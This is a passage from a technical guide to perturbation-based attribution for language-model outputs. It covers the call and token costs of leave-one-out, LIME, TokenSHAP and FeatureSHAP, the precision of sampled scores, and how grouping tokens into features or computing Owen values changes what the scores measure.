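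For a verdict from a text-only model, the user can ask for a one-word answer or extract the verdict from a longer one. The share of matching answers is a rough measure when the sample is small. With 20 answers, a share of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. TF-IDF is best kept for questions about wording, such as which instruction made the model use a certain phrase. For code, a measure such as CodeBLEU, which also compares program structure, is usually better than either text similarity.

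Deletion is a sensible default for sentences, list items and table fields, because the remaining text usually still reads normally. For single words inside a sentence, it is safer to repeat the analysis with a neutral replacement. If a word scores high under deletion but not under replacement, the user should read the altered prompts and their answers, because the model may have reacted to the broken sentence, or the replacement may have restored the missing information.

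## Counting the cost on long inputs

Almost any setting of LIME or TokenSHAP is affordable on a ten-word prompt. On a prompt of several thousand tokens, one setting can cost fifty cents, another can cost hundreds of dollars, and some would never finish. A user can predict this beforehand from the number of times the method runs the model and the number of tokens the model reads and writes each time.

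### Model calls

The table below gives the number of calls for a prompt of n units. It includes permutation sampling, which estimates Shapley values by averaging over m random orders of the units instead of every order. For "Sort list descending", one possible order is "descending", "Sort", "list". The prompts are "descending", "Sort descending" and the full prompt, and the three words contribute 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, in that order. Each order takes about n calls, so m orders take about m × n.

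| Method | Model calls | 8 units | 20 units | 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 9 | 21 | 201 |
| Sliding window of 3 units | 8(n − 2) | 48 | 144 | 1,584 |
| LIME, default setting | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders | about 100n | 800 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| TokenSHAP, ratio 0.1 | larger of n and 0.1 × 2ⁿ | 25 | 104,857 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Exact Shapley or Banzhaf | 2ⁿ | 256 | 1,048,576 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

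TokenSHAP also needs one call for the full prompt. Its sampling ratio is a share of all possible coalitions, so limiting a run to 1,000 calls requires a ratio of about 0.001 for 20 units and about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁸ for 200. On long prompts, the only workable choices are to set the ratio to zero or put a hard cap on the number of coalitions.

Storing and reusing responses reduces some of these counts. Naudot and colleagues count every position of the sliding window separately, but neighbouring windows of three units share half their coalitions, so with stored responses the method needs only 4(n − 1) calls, or 796 for 200 units. LIME's 5,000 samples of an eight-unit prompt contain at most 256 different prompts, so reuse removes about 95% of the calls.

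Researchers can also limit input length to allow for a calculation they never run. Vitale and colleagues excluded prompts with more than 12 units from their tests of FeatureSHAP because exact Shapley values require evaluating every coalition, or 4,096 for 12 units. This removed about 13% of the prompts from one dataset and 6% from the other. But they also report running FeatureSHAP at a sampling ratio of zero, which takes 13 calls for 12 units, so at that setting they could have kept the longer prompts.

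### Tokens read and written

Providers charge by the token, and long prompts also take longer to process on a private machine. When leave-one-out removes single tokens, it creates one altered prompt for each token, and each is one token shorter than the original. The altered prompts for a 200-token prompt contain 200 × 199 = 39,800 tokens in total. For a 10,000-token prompt, which is 50 times as long, they contain about 100 million, or about 2,500 times as many.

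Using larger units proportionally reduces the number of tokens the model processes. If the 200-token prompt is divided into eight units of 25 tokens, each altered prompt has 175 tokens, and the model processes 1,400 tokens across all eight. In general, leave-one-out over g equal units of an L-token prompt requires processing L × g tokens, including one pass over the full prompt.

LIME samples and random coalitions keep about half the units on average, so M calls on an L-token prompt process about M × L / 2 tokens. With LIME's default of 5,000 samples, the model processes about 25 million tokens for the 10,000-token prompt. That is a quarter of the leave-one-out total, but 5,000 samples are too few to estimate 10,000 separate coefficients.

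The model also generates a new answer for every altered prompt, unless the value function scores a fixed answer. With answers of 300 tokens, leave-one-out on the 200-token prompt produces 60,300 tokens of output, more than the 40,000 tokens it takes as input. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, so the answers account for most of the bill on short prompts.

According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, reasoning models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden reasoning tokens before answering, and OpenAI bills these as output. In its example usage report, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the developer pays for about seven times as many output tokens as the answer contains.

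OpenAI lets developers cap the output, but the cap includes the reasoning, so a model can reach it before writing any visible text. An empty response has no similarity to the original answer, which can badly distort the scores by making the words missing from that prompt seem essential. The interface marks these responses as incomplete, and the user should rerun them with a higher cap instead of scoring them.

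The following formula gives the cost of a run of M calls:

$$C=M\,\bigl[\,p_{\text{in}}\,(F+sL)+p_{\text{out}}\,(T+R)\,\bigr]$$

Here p_in and p_out are the prices per input and output token, L is the length of the text that is split into units, and s is the average share of that text left in an altered prompt. F is the length of any text that stays in every prompt, such as a system prompt. T is the length of the visible answer, and R is the number of reasoning tokens. s is close to 1 for leave-one-out with many units and about 0.5 for LIME. Ten trial calls usually give good enough estimates of T and R. These calls should use altered prompts, because a model may respond to a broken prompt with a long request for clarification.

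### The price of one explanation

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Batches, which the provider processes when it has capacity, cost half as much. OpenAI charged the same rates for GPT-6 Sol in September. The table shows the cost, at these rates, of explaining one 300-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt, without reasoning tokens.

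| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 20 sections | 21 | 0.2 million | 6,300 | $0.46 | $0.23 |
| Leave-one-out, 400 sentences | 401 | 4 million | 0.12 million | $9.20 | $4.60 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 5,000 | 25 million | 1.5 million | $65 | $32.50 |
| Leave-one-out, 10,000 tokens | 10,001 | 100 million | 3 million | $230 | $115 |
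| Permutation sampling, 400 sentences, 100 orders | 39,902 | 200 million | 12 million | $520 | $260 |

Reasoning tokens can raise these prices a lot. An extra 1,024 per call would raise the price of leave-one-out over sentences from $9.20 to $13.31, and an extra 10,000 would raise it to $49.30.

The choice of model affects the cost even more. At Anthropic's rates, token-level leave-one-out would cost $11.50 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $920 with Claude Fable 5.2. But a user can't explain Fable's answer by running the altered prompts on Haiku, because the scores would describe how Haiku responds to the prompt. Rauba and colleagues compared seven models and found that they ranked the same words very differently, so there is reason to expect the two explanations to differ.

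### From 2²⁰⁰ to 2⁸

Vitale and colleagues illustrate the benefit of grouping tokens with a 200-token input divided into eight units, which reduces what they call the "theoretical space" from 2²⁰⁰ coalitions to 2⁸. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares two exact calculations, and nobody could run the larger one because 2²⁰⁰ calls would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years at a billion calls per second.

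Vitale and colleagues use this example to support the claim that FeatureSHAP usually needs far fewer calls than TokenSHAP or LIME. Neither TokenSHAP nor LIME runs 2²⁰⁰ calls. LIME runs as many samples as the user requests, regardless of the number of units. At a ratio of zero, TokenSHAP makes 201 calls for 200 tokens and FeatureSHAP makes 9 for eight units. The actual saving over TokenSHAP is therefore a factor of 22 in calls and 25 in tokens read.

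That is still a large saving, but the better argument for grouping is that with eight units, a user can run all 256 coalitions and get exact Shapley values. Each token appears in half the coalitions, so the model reads 25,600 tokens, compared with 40,000 for leave-one-out over the 200 tokens. With 300-token answers at the Sonnet rates, the exact values cost $0.82 and the leave-one-out scores cost $0.68. The user can therefore choose between a simple score for every token and a much more informative score for every group at almost the same cost.

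FeatureSHAP needs an extra call for grouping because it uses a language model to divide written instructions into units. Vitale and colleagues also warn that the measures they use to compare answers, CodeBLEU for code and BERTScore for text, take noticeable time for each response.

### What more calls buy

For the difference of means that Horovicz and Goldshmidt use, the standard error is about 2σ/√M with uniformly random coalitions, where σ is the standard deviation of v(S). To reach a standard error of ε, a run therefore needs

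$$M\approx\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

With a σ of 0.2 and a target of 0.01, this comes to 1,600 calls. Halving the error to 0.005 takes 6,400.

Whether an error of 0.01 is small enough depends on the size of the scores, which tend to shrink as the number of units grows. Suppose the scores add up to 1. With eight units, the average score is 0.125, and about 41 calls reduce the standard error to half that average. With 200 units, the average is 0.005, and the same relative precision takes 25,600 calls.

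This comparison assumes that σ is 0.2 in both cases, which is reasonable if a few units or the model's own randomness cause most of the variation. If all 200 units contributed equally and independently, σ would be only about 0.035, and 800 calls would be enough. The user can get a rough estimate of σ from a pilot run of about 50 random coalitions, then work out how many calls to make.

Fitting a linear surrogate to the same responses often gives more precise scores, as the earlier sections showed, but it also needs more samples as the number of units grows. If τ is the typical error of the surrogate's predictions, the standard error of a coefficient is about

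$$\frac{2\tau}{\sqrt{M-n-1}}$$

when the coalitions are uniformly random and the fit has no ridge penalty. With 500 calls and a τ of 0.1, this is 0.009 for eight units and 0.012 for 200. With 210 calls, it is 0.014 for eight units and 0.067 for 200, because the fit has hardly more data points than coefficients.

A long prompt is also more likely to contain at least one irrelevant word that scores high by chance. If the standard error is 0.01, the highest score among 200 words with no effect will typically be about 0.027, compared with about 0.014 among eight such units. Some of the highest-scoring words in a long prompt are therefore likely to be noise, and users who look only at those words should check them by deleting them in a separate test.

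In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) measured how the quality of an explanation improves with the number of calls. They took questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers depend on facts from several documents, and scored the sentences of the supplied text. The value of a coalition was the average log probability of the tokens in the model's original answer.

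Their method, CAMAB, chooses each coalition in the light of the results so far. It keeps an estimate of every sentence's contribution, along with a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. In each round, it does the following:

1. Draw a random but plausible contribution for every sentence, with wider variation where the estimate is uncertain.
2. Keep the sentences whose drawn contribution is positive.
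3. Run the model on that coalition and update the estimates.

The method therefore uses most of its calls on sentences that seem to help, while still testing those whose effect is uncertain. Pan and colleagues compared it with KernelSHAP on Llama 3.1 8B by removing the three highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the value fell. A larger drop means that the method had found sentences that matter more.

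| Model calls | Drop with CAMAB | Drop with KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

CAMAB is far ahead at 20 calls. The altered prompts kept about 17 sentences on average, so the full texts had roughly twice as many, and 20 calls are too few to determine that many coefficients. Most of the gap has closed by 60 calls, and KernelSHAP is slightly ahead at 100. Pan and colleagues say that methods with broader sampling may give better scores when many calls are available. An adaptive method works well for finding a few important sentences in a few dozen calls, but it estimates the scores of unimportant sentences poorly because it mostly leaves them out.

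Leave-one-out has no sampling error of this kind, because its coalitions are fixed. If the model samples its answers, though, the scores are still noisy, and the noise is harder to overcome on long prompts. Suppose the similarity scores of repeated answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting an effect of 0.005 with a standard error of 0.0025 then takes 400 answers per token, or 80,000 calls for 200 tokens.

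### Repeated information

Long documents often state the same fact several times. Removing just one of these statements then has no effect, so leave-one-out gives each of them a score of zero, as it did for the two requests for an answer in French. Making more calls to repeat the run doesn't change these scores.

Random coalitions give repeated information more credit, but still not much. Suppose a report states a figure in five places and the model needs to see it only once. Each statement matters only if the other four are missing, which happens in one in 16 uniformly random coalitions. The Banzhaf value of each statement is therefore 1/16, or about 0.06, while its Shapley value is 0.2. The Shapley value is higher because it gives more weight to very small coalitions, in which the other statements are more likely to be missing.

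Deleting units in pairs can reveal such repetition if a fact appears only twice. Eight groups form only 28 pairs, but 200 tokens form 19,900, and testing them all would cost about $68 at the Sonnet rates with 300-token answers.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect repetition with less computation by using the uncertainty that CAMAB records as it runs. One HotpotQA question asks whether Dictyosperma and Huernia are both genera. After 200 rounds on its 11 sentences, the estimates for two sentences about Huernia had a correlation of 0.18, which Pan and colleagues interpret as a sign that one sentence can replace the other. This is weak evidence because the correlation depends on which sentences CAMAB ran together, and the model's responses affect it only through CAMAB's choice of coalitions. Deleting the two sentences separately and then together would test the idea directly and take only four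 calls, including one for the full prompt.

### Savings that keep the same units

A user who needs scores for single tokens can still reduce the number of model calls. The simplest step is to store the text of every response as well as its value. The main benefit is that the user can later try another value function, such as embeddings instead of TF-IDF, without running the model again. Storing responses saves few calls within a run, because random coalitions of a long prompt rarely repeat. The exception is LIME's empty prompts. LIME picks the number of words to delete uniformly at random, so 5,000 samples of a 200-word prompt include about 25 empty ones.

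Batch processing halves the price at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It suits LIME and TokenSHAP well because both can draw all their coalitions before the first call. CAMAB can't take full advantage of it, since each coalition depends on the previous response.

Reusing the start of the prompt can also reduce computation. In most chat models, the internal result for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the server can compute that part once and reuse it. When leave-one-out deletes token i, the first i − 1 tokens stay the same, so about half of each prompt is reusable on average. On a private machine, this cuts the work for a 200-token prompt from 39,800 tokens to 19,900.

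Commercial services reuse text less freely. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, the match must be exact from the first token, and reuse works only for prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, in steps of 128. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI says the service searches backward through saved breakpoints in the prompt, so the reusable text may end well before the deleted token. Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price for stored text with Sonnet 5.5. If the service could reuse everything before each deleted token, the $230 run in the price table would cost about $135, but the actual saving would be smaller.

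Caching saves almost nothing on random coalitions. If each unit has an even chance of deletion, an altered prompt keeps only one unit on average before the first gap, and the cache can't reuse anything after that gap. Caching helps more with text that stays in every prompt. Suppose a 5,000-token system prompt comes before a 200-token question, and the user scores only the question. Over 201 calls, reading the system prompt costs $2.01 at the normal Sonnet rate and $0.11 with caching. The first call must store the text before the others start, and the standard cache lasts only five minutes. Moving fixed text to the front would make more of it reusable, but it would also change the prompt the user wants to explain.

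Scoring a fixed answer avoids generating new ones. A model needs a separate step for every token it writes, but it can compute the probabilities of all 300 tokens of an existing answer in one step. For people who run open-weight models, this is often the largest reduction in computation available. It is less suitable for reasoning models, because scoring an answer without the hidden reasoning measures how likely the model is to give that answer without reasoning first.

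*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) speeds up generation without holding the answer fixed. Altered prompts often lead to an answer the model has already given for another coalition. The method stores these answers and checks in one step whether the model would produce any of them again. The model generates a new answer token by token only if none matches. The result is the same as with ordinary generation, provided the model always picks its most likely token.

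### Measured run times

Enouen and colleagues timed permutation sampling on ten documents, using 100 random orders and a single A100 graphics processor. Scoring the tokens took 20.3 hours for T5-XXL and 12.3 hours for the smaller T5-large. Examining only the important documents in detail gave most of the speed-up, reducing the times to 1.96 hours and 49 minutes. Reusing stored answers reduced them further, to 1.10 hours and 10 minutes. The models and hardware are older, but the results show that the benefit of reusing answers varies a good deal between models.

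They also tested a version of T5 that processes each document separately before combining them. Because removing one document leaves the others unaffected, the method can process every document once and reuse the results for all coalitions. Scoring whole documents this way took 2.75 minutes with one coalition at a time and 8.5 seconds with 100 at a time. An ordinary chat model can't reuse results this way, since each document affects how the model processes the text after it, but running many coalitions together is still faster.

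More recently, Pan and colleagues ran 100 calls per question on Llama 3.1 8B through a commercial interface. CAMAB took 33.9 seconds per question and KernelSHAP took 36.9, or roughly a third of a second per call. CAMAB's prompts were about 8% shorter on average (2,085 tokens compared with 2,258), which accounts for nearly all of the difference in time. At that speed, LIME's default 5,000 samples would take about half an hour if they ran one after another. However, KernelSHAP could send many of its prompts at once and finish well before CAMAB, which has to wait for each response.

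Run times are less reliable than counts of calls and tokens. Naudot and colleagues timed their methods twice for each number of units. The sliding window took slightly less time on the longest symptom lists, even though it made more calls. They attributed this to network delays and differences in answer length. A published run time is therefore useful for planning only if it comes with the number of calls, the number of tokens read and written, and how many calls ran at once.

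## Grouping tokens into features before scoring

Scoring larger pieces of a prompt requires fewer model calls but changes what the scores measure. A *feature group* is a set of tokens related by meaning or syntax, such as one requirement in a coding request, that a method keeps or deletes as a unit. FeatureSHAP, which Vitale and colleagues designed for software engineering, runs TokenSHAP's procedure on such groups. The user has to choose the group boundaries, and different boundaries can give different scores for the same model and prompt.

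### How FeatureSHAP works

FeatureSHAP has three parts, and a user can replace any of them. The *splitter* divides the input into groups. It must put every token in exactly one group and leave the wording unchanged. The *modifier* alters the groups that a coalition leaves out, in this case by deleting them. The *comparator* is the value function, which measures how similar the new output is to the original.

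For program code, the splitter uses Tree-sitter, a parser that turns a program into a tree of its grammatical parts. The function's declaration becomes one group, and each top-level statement in the body becomes another. In their preprint of December 2025, Vitale and colleagues show a Python method with four units, shortened here:

```python
def create_instance(self, body, project_id=None):       # unit 1
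    response = self.get_conn().instances().insert(...)  # unit 2
    operation_name = response["name"]                   # unit 3
    self._wait_for_operation_to_complete(...)           # unit 4
```

GPT-4.1 nano summarised the method as creating a new compute instance and waiting for the operation to finish. At the paper's sampling ratio of zero, FeatureSHAP removes each of the four units in turn, has the model summarise the remaining code, and compares each new summary with the original. The declaration scored 45.53% and the line that stores the operation's name scored 0.00%. The scores add up to 100%, so the other two statements share the remaining 54.47%.

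The high score for the declaration makes sense because the name `create_instance` contains half of the summary. The score of zero is harder to interpret. If FeatureSHAP normalises its scores as TokenSHAP does, the lowest-scoring unit gets zero whatever its effect.

The parser reliably finds where statements begin, but a statement can be very long. If the whole body of a function sits inside one loop, the function has only two units. Deleting the declaration also leaves a body without a header, which isn't valid Python.

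For instructions in plain English, the splitter is a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Its prompt contains three examples of correct splits and tells it to copy exact pieces of the text, including spaces and line breaks. FeatureSHAP then joins the pieces and checks that they reproduce the original, which catches any paraphrase or omission. One of the three examples describes a function that searches JSON files, a common format for storing data, and divides the description into nine units:

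| Unit | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The task: find a string in the JSON files of a directory and its subdirectories |
| 2 | Scan the directory for JSON files |
| 3 | Check each file for the string |
| 4 | "Note that:" |
| 5 | Match upper and lower case exactly, and search the data structure |
| 6 | "not just as a substring in the file content" |
| 7 | Return an empty list if nothing matches |
| 8 | "The function should output with:" |
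| 9 | A list of file paths |

Nine scores are easier to read than over a hundred token scores, but this split has weaknesses. Units 4 and 8 mean nothing without the text that follows them. Unit 5 contains two requirements, so a high score would not show which of them affected the code. Deleting unit 5 leaves "Note that: not just as a substring in the file content", so removing even a large unit can leave broken text. Units 2 and 3 mostly repeat unit 1 in more detail, so deleting any one of the three may change little. At a ratio of zero, all three could therefore score low even though they describe the main task.

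The comparator depends on the type of output. For code, FeatureSHAP uses CodeBLEU, which combines the overlap of short token sequences with similarity in syntax and data flow between variables. For text, it uses BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words in context. Vitale and colleagues did not score code by whether it passes its tests, because the original and new programs could both fail and get the same score even if they were very different.

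Both measures can miss a small but decisive change. A function that sorts in ascending order looks almost the same as one that sorts in descending order, so CodeBLEU can rate them as highly similar. BERTScore may handle negation poorly, as Cao found other embedding comparisons do.

### How reliable the splitter is

Vitale and colleagues ran the language-model splitter ten times on each prompt in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. For at least half of the prompts, all ten splits were identical. On average, the most common split of a prompt appeared in 86% of the runs, but for the least stable prompts it appeared in only two of the ten runs. Running FeatureSHAP twice on such a prompt may give scores for two different sets of units, so it is best to save the split and reuse it.

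One of the authors also split 400 of the prompts by hand. The authors compared these splits with the language model's using Pk, the probability that two tokens a fixed distance apart are wrongly grouped together or wrongly separated, relative to the manual split. The model's Pk was 0.121, compared with 0.259 for a rule that splits the text at full stops.

The language model therefore reproduces this author's splits much better than the simple rule does. But its prompt included examples of the desired kind of split, which the simple rule could not use, and another person might have chosen different boundaries. The test also doesn't show that the model whose output FeatureSHAP explains relies on the same units.

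### Group scores and summed token scores

Adding up the scores of a group's tokens generally gives a different result from scoring the group as one unit. In the worked example, "Sort list descending", suppose "list" and "descending" form a group. The prompt then has only two units and four coalitions. The group adds 0.2 to the empty prompt and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to "Sort", so its Shapley value is

$$\tfrac12(0.2)+\tfrac12(0.6)=0.400$$

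The two words' separate Shapley values add up to 0.417. The score for "Sort" also changes, from 0.583 to 0.600, although "Sort" is the same unit in both cases.

The difference of 0.017 comes from the three-word bonus of 0.1. With three units, "list" and "descending" each receive a third of the bonus, but as a group they count as one unit and receive half of it between them.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose an answer requires ten particular words, nine in one sentence and one in another. Each word has a Shapley value of 0.1, so the sums are 0.9 for the long sentence and 0.1 for the short one. If the sentences are scored as units instead, each gets 0.5, because the answer fails if either is removed. Summing therefore tends to give long groups higher scores when many words are necessary together.

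A group's leave-one-out score can be higher or lower than the sum of its members' scores. "List" and "descending" score 0.3 and 0.4 separately but 0.6 as a group. The two requests for an answer in French each score zero separately, but as a group they are credited with the whole effect. With Banzhaf values, a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores only when exactly two units merge. For example, the Banzhaf values of the three words total 0.975, but the full prompt scores 1 as a single unit.

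Summing can also make an irrelevant sentence look important. Suppose that deleting any one of its 25 tokens breaks the sentence and lowers the similarity by 0.01, but deleting the whole sentence changes nothing. The 25 drops add up to 0.25, but the sentence scores zero when it is deleted as a unit. Vitale and colleagues point out that FeatureSHAP's scores are not sums of token scores, but they sum TokenSHAP's scores over each group when they compare the two methods. The summing may therefore account for part of any difference between the methods.

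### The Owen value

A user may want scores for both the groups and the tokens inside them, with the token scores in each group adding up to the group's score. The *Owen value*, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1977, guarantees this. It divides the total among the groups by the Shapley rule, then divides each group's share among its members.

Equivalently, it is a Shapley value that averages only over the orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively, as *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. In the worked example, this rules out the two orders with "Sort" in the middle. In the remaining four, "list" contributes 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, for an average of 0.175.

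| Unit | Shapley value | Owen value |
|---|---|---|
| "Sort" | 0.583 | 0.600 |
| "list" | 0.183 | 0.175 |
| "descending" | 0.233 | 0.225 |
| "list" and "descending" added | 0.417 | 0.400 |

The two words' Owen values add up to exactly the group's score. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) gives the general formula. If M is the set of groups and unit i belongs to group B, it is

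$$\sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{B\}}\ \sum_{T\subseteq B\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(Q\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q\cup T)}{|M|\binom{|M|-1}{|R|}\;|B|\binom{|B|-1}{|T|}}$$

where Q contains all the units of the groups in R. Other groups are therefore always either complete or absent, and only the unit's own group appears in part. For 20 units in five groups of four, this leaves 1,152 different coalitions out of more than a million.

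The following function estimates Owen values from random orders. `groups` is a list of lists of unit numbers, and `v` takes a set of units and returns the set's value. `v` should store its results, because the function calls it twice on most sets.

```python
import random

def owen(groups, v, orders=200, seed=0):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    scores = {i: 0.0 for g in groups for i in g}
    for _ in range(orders):
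        kept = frozenset()
        for group in rng.sample(groups, len(groups)):
            for i in rng.sample(group, len(group)):
                scores[i] += (v(kept | {i}) - v(kept)) / orders
                kept |= {i}
    return scores
```

According to *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021), the Owen value keeps the efficiency property, so the scores still add up to the total. It equals the Shapley value when every unit is its own group. But units in different groups can get different scores even when they contribute equally. For example, if an answer requires three words and two of them form a group, the ungrouped word scores 0.5 and the other two score 0.25 each, whereas all three would have a Shapley value of 1/3.

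The same idea works for groups within groups, such as words within sentences within paragraphs. *ShapBPT* (2026) credits the partition explainer in the SHAP library with pioneering this extension for images, and the library also offers it for text. The explainer works down a tree of groups. Where a group splits in two, the explainer assigns each half the average of what that half adds with and without the other half.

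In the version *ShapBPT* describes, if the method does not split a group further, it divides the group's score equally among its members. Neighbouring tokens may therefore have identical scores only because the method never separated them.

Enouen and colleagues apply these values to the structure of long documents. *SCAR* (2025) uses them in training to divide the reward for a model's response among the response's phrases. It finds the phrases with a constituency parse, which breaks a sentence into nested grammatical parts, and computes the scores with the SHAP library.

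### Sentences and fields

Sentences are the easiest groups to find in ordinary prose, but they work less well when one sentence contains several facts or requirements. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *CafGa*, which presents a tool for drawing groups by hand. GPT-4o mini decided not to recommend a restaurant to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Scoring by sentence showed that two sentences mattered most, but not whether the model had used the fact that steak tartare was the only dish.

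A user then divided those sentences into phrases, and the phrases about the only dish and the customer's taste received high scores. A measure of faithfulness rose from 0.77 to 0.96. It tracks how quickly the prediction changes as the highest-scoring words are removed and returns as they are added back. Smaller units can improve this measure even if their boundaries are poor, because the test can remove a decisive word without removing the rest of its sentence. The rise shows that sentences were too coarse here, but not that these phrases were the best choice.

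Structured data is already divided into fields. In TabSHAP, Chaudhary and colleagues write each field without spaces, as in "age:50", so splitting the text at spaces separates the fields. Scoring single tokens would cause a worse problem here than bad grammar. If "50" is two tokens, deleting the "5" changes the person's age to 0, and the model responds to false information instead of missing information.

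Grouping tokens by field has limits too. A doctor's letter has no fixed labels to split at, and the information in fields often overlaps. Someone's occupation reveals a good deal about their education, so deleting either field alone may have little effect on the output. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that TabSHAP does not measure such interactions.

### Dependency parses

A dependency parse links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, with the main verb usually at the top. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) scores single words and uses this tree only to limit which coalitions it runs. Vitale and colleagues incorrectly describe it as scoring a phrase such as "descending order" as one unit.

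The allowed coalitions at each level of the tree contain all the words from higher levels and any selection of words from that level. A word's score is its average contribution to the allowed coalitions from its own level and above. In "Sort list descending", suppose "Sort" is at the top and the other two words both depend on it:

- "Sort" can join only the empty prompt, so it scores 0.4.
- "List" can join the empty prompt, "Sort" and "Sort descending". It adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so it scores 0.2.
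- "Descending" can join the empty prompt, "Sort" and "Sort list". It adds 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, so it scores 0.267.

The scores add up to 0.867 instead of 1 because the method does not satisfy efficiency, as Amara and colleagues acknowledge. The top word's score also comes from a single comparison, between an empty prompt and that word alone, which in this example gives the smallest of the four contributions "Sort" can make.

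The result also depends on the parse. If the parser attaches "descending" to "list" instead of "Sort", "descending" moves down a level and the score of "list" falls to 0.15, although the model's behaviour is the same. Amara and colleagues warn that spaCy, the parser they use, sometimes produces questionable parses and is less accurate outside English. They recommend the method only for simple English sentences. The method explains only the next token and needs that token's probability. Longer texts require a separate tree for each sentence, so the method can miss connections between sentences.

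Amara and colleagues compared SyntaxShap with other methods by keeping the highest-scoring half of the words and measuring how far the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens fell. Lower figures are better. These are the results for a set of general factual statements:

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.711 | 0.572 |
| LIME | 0.689 | 0.590 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.760 | 0.257 |
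| Shapley values from random orders | 0.786 | 0.283 |
| SHAP's partition explainer | 0.708 | 0.546 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.350 |

SyntaxShap has the best result for Mistral 7B, but leave-one-out and ordinary Shapley estimates are clearly better for GPT-2. Oddly, those two methods do worse than random scores on Mistral. This could be a real difference between the models or a fault in how the experiment ran the methods on Mistral. Until someone explains it, SyntaxShap's lead on Mistral is weak evidence that the parse helps.

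A variant, SyntaxShap-W, divides each score by the word's level in the tree, on the assumption that words near the top matter more. This makes it a poor choice for finding out which words matter to the model, because its scores partly reflect that assumption.

### What larger units make easier

The best argument for grouping is that people can act on the result. A developer can rewrite a requirement that the model seems to neglect, but can't tell what to change from a score for half a word. In a small study by Boyle and colleagues, four people who work with AI chose the most helpful of three explanations for each of ten examples. They chose groups drawn by people 64% of the time, groups from MExGen 28% of the time, and groups from SHAP's partition explainer 8% of the time. MExGen is an automatic method that starts with large units and refines them. The study measured helpfulness, which is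 not the same as faithfulness.

Larger units also have larger effects, which are easier to tell apart from noise. In the example from the section on cost, measuring an effect of 0.005 took 400 answers per token. If deleting a group of 20 such tokens lowers the similarity by 0.1, a single answer gives the same relative precision.

Grouping also tends to leave less broken text and makes exact Shapley values affordable.

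Even with well-chosen groups, a low score is ambiguous. Vitale and colleagues note that the model may have ignored a requirement or met it without needing the instruction. The JSON example probably contains a case of the second kind, because a function that collects matching files in a list will return an empty list when there are none, whether or not the prompt asks for it. The developer has to read the generated code to tell which happened.

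### What groups can hide

A group can score zero even if removing one of its words would change the output. Suppose a user asks for a function that reverses a list and adds, "Do not use recursion." The model writes a loop. Without that sentence, it still writes a loop, so the sentence scores zero. But if only the word "not" is removed, the instruction becomes "Do use recursion", and the model writes a recursive function.

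The Owen value can reveal this if the user treats "not" as one unit and the rest of the sentence as another. Suppose the output's value is 1 for a loop and 0 for a recursive function, the first sentence stays in place, and a stray "not" has no effect. Then "not" scores 0.5 and the rest of the sentence scores −0.5. The two scores cancel, so the group seems irrelevant. A user who looks inside only the high-scoring groups would miss these opposing effects.

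Single-word scores for negation also need careful reading. Amara and colleagues examined 22 sentences for which Mistral's prediction seemed to ignore a negation, as in "A father is not a father." SyntaxShap ranked the negation word first in more than 80% of them. The authors had expected a low rank and interpret the result as a mismatch between the model's reasoning and people's. A simpler interpretation is that "not" changed the probability of the predicted word even though the prediction made no sense, an effect that a score for the whole phrase would have hidden.

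Groups reflect what the user considers meaningful. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely on fragments of words, their positions or other statistical cues that cross group boundaries. How the user groups tokens can also affect the ranking. A requirement kept as one group may score 0.45 and rank first, but if the user splits it into three groups that score 0.15 each, all three may rank below another requirement that scores 0.2.

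### Drawing the groups

A few rules avoid most of these problems:

- Put one requirement or fact in each group, and keep introductory phrases such as "Note that:" with the text they introduce.
- Put repeated information in one group, even if it appears in different places.
- Test words such as "not", "only" and "unless" separately. One extra model call per word is enough for a first check if the model's answers are stable.
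- Choose the boundaries before looking at any scores, and publish them with the results.
- Read some of the altered prompts before paying for a full run.

The `token_scores` function from the TokenSHAP section accepts phrases or sentences as units. If the units already include their spaces and line breaks, as FeatureSHAP's do, the code should join them with an empty string instead of a space.

It also helps to repeat the analysis with a second reasonable split. If a requirement ranks first under both, the result probably doesn't depend on the boundaries. If the ranking changes, the user should report both sets of scores.

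## Starting with large units and refining them

A long document usually contains a few passages that shaped the answer and many that had no effect. Scoring every word wastes most of the model calls on the passages that had no effect. A coarse-to-fine search avoids this by looking closely only where a large unit has already scored high:

1. Split the text into large units, such as chunks or paragraphs, and score each one.
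2. Keep the few units with the highest scores.
3. Split those into smaller units and score them.
4. Repeat until the units are as small as the user needs.

### A worked count

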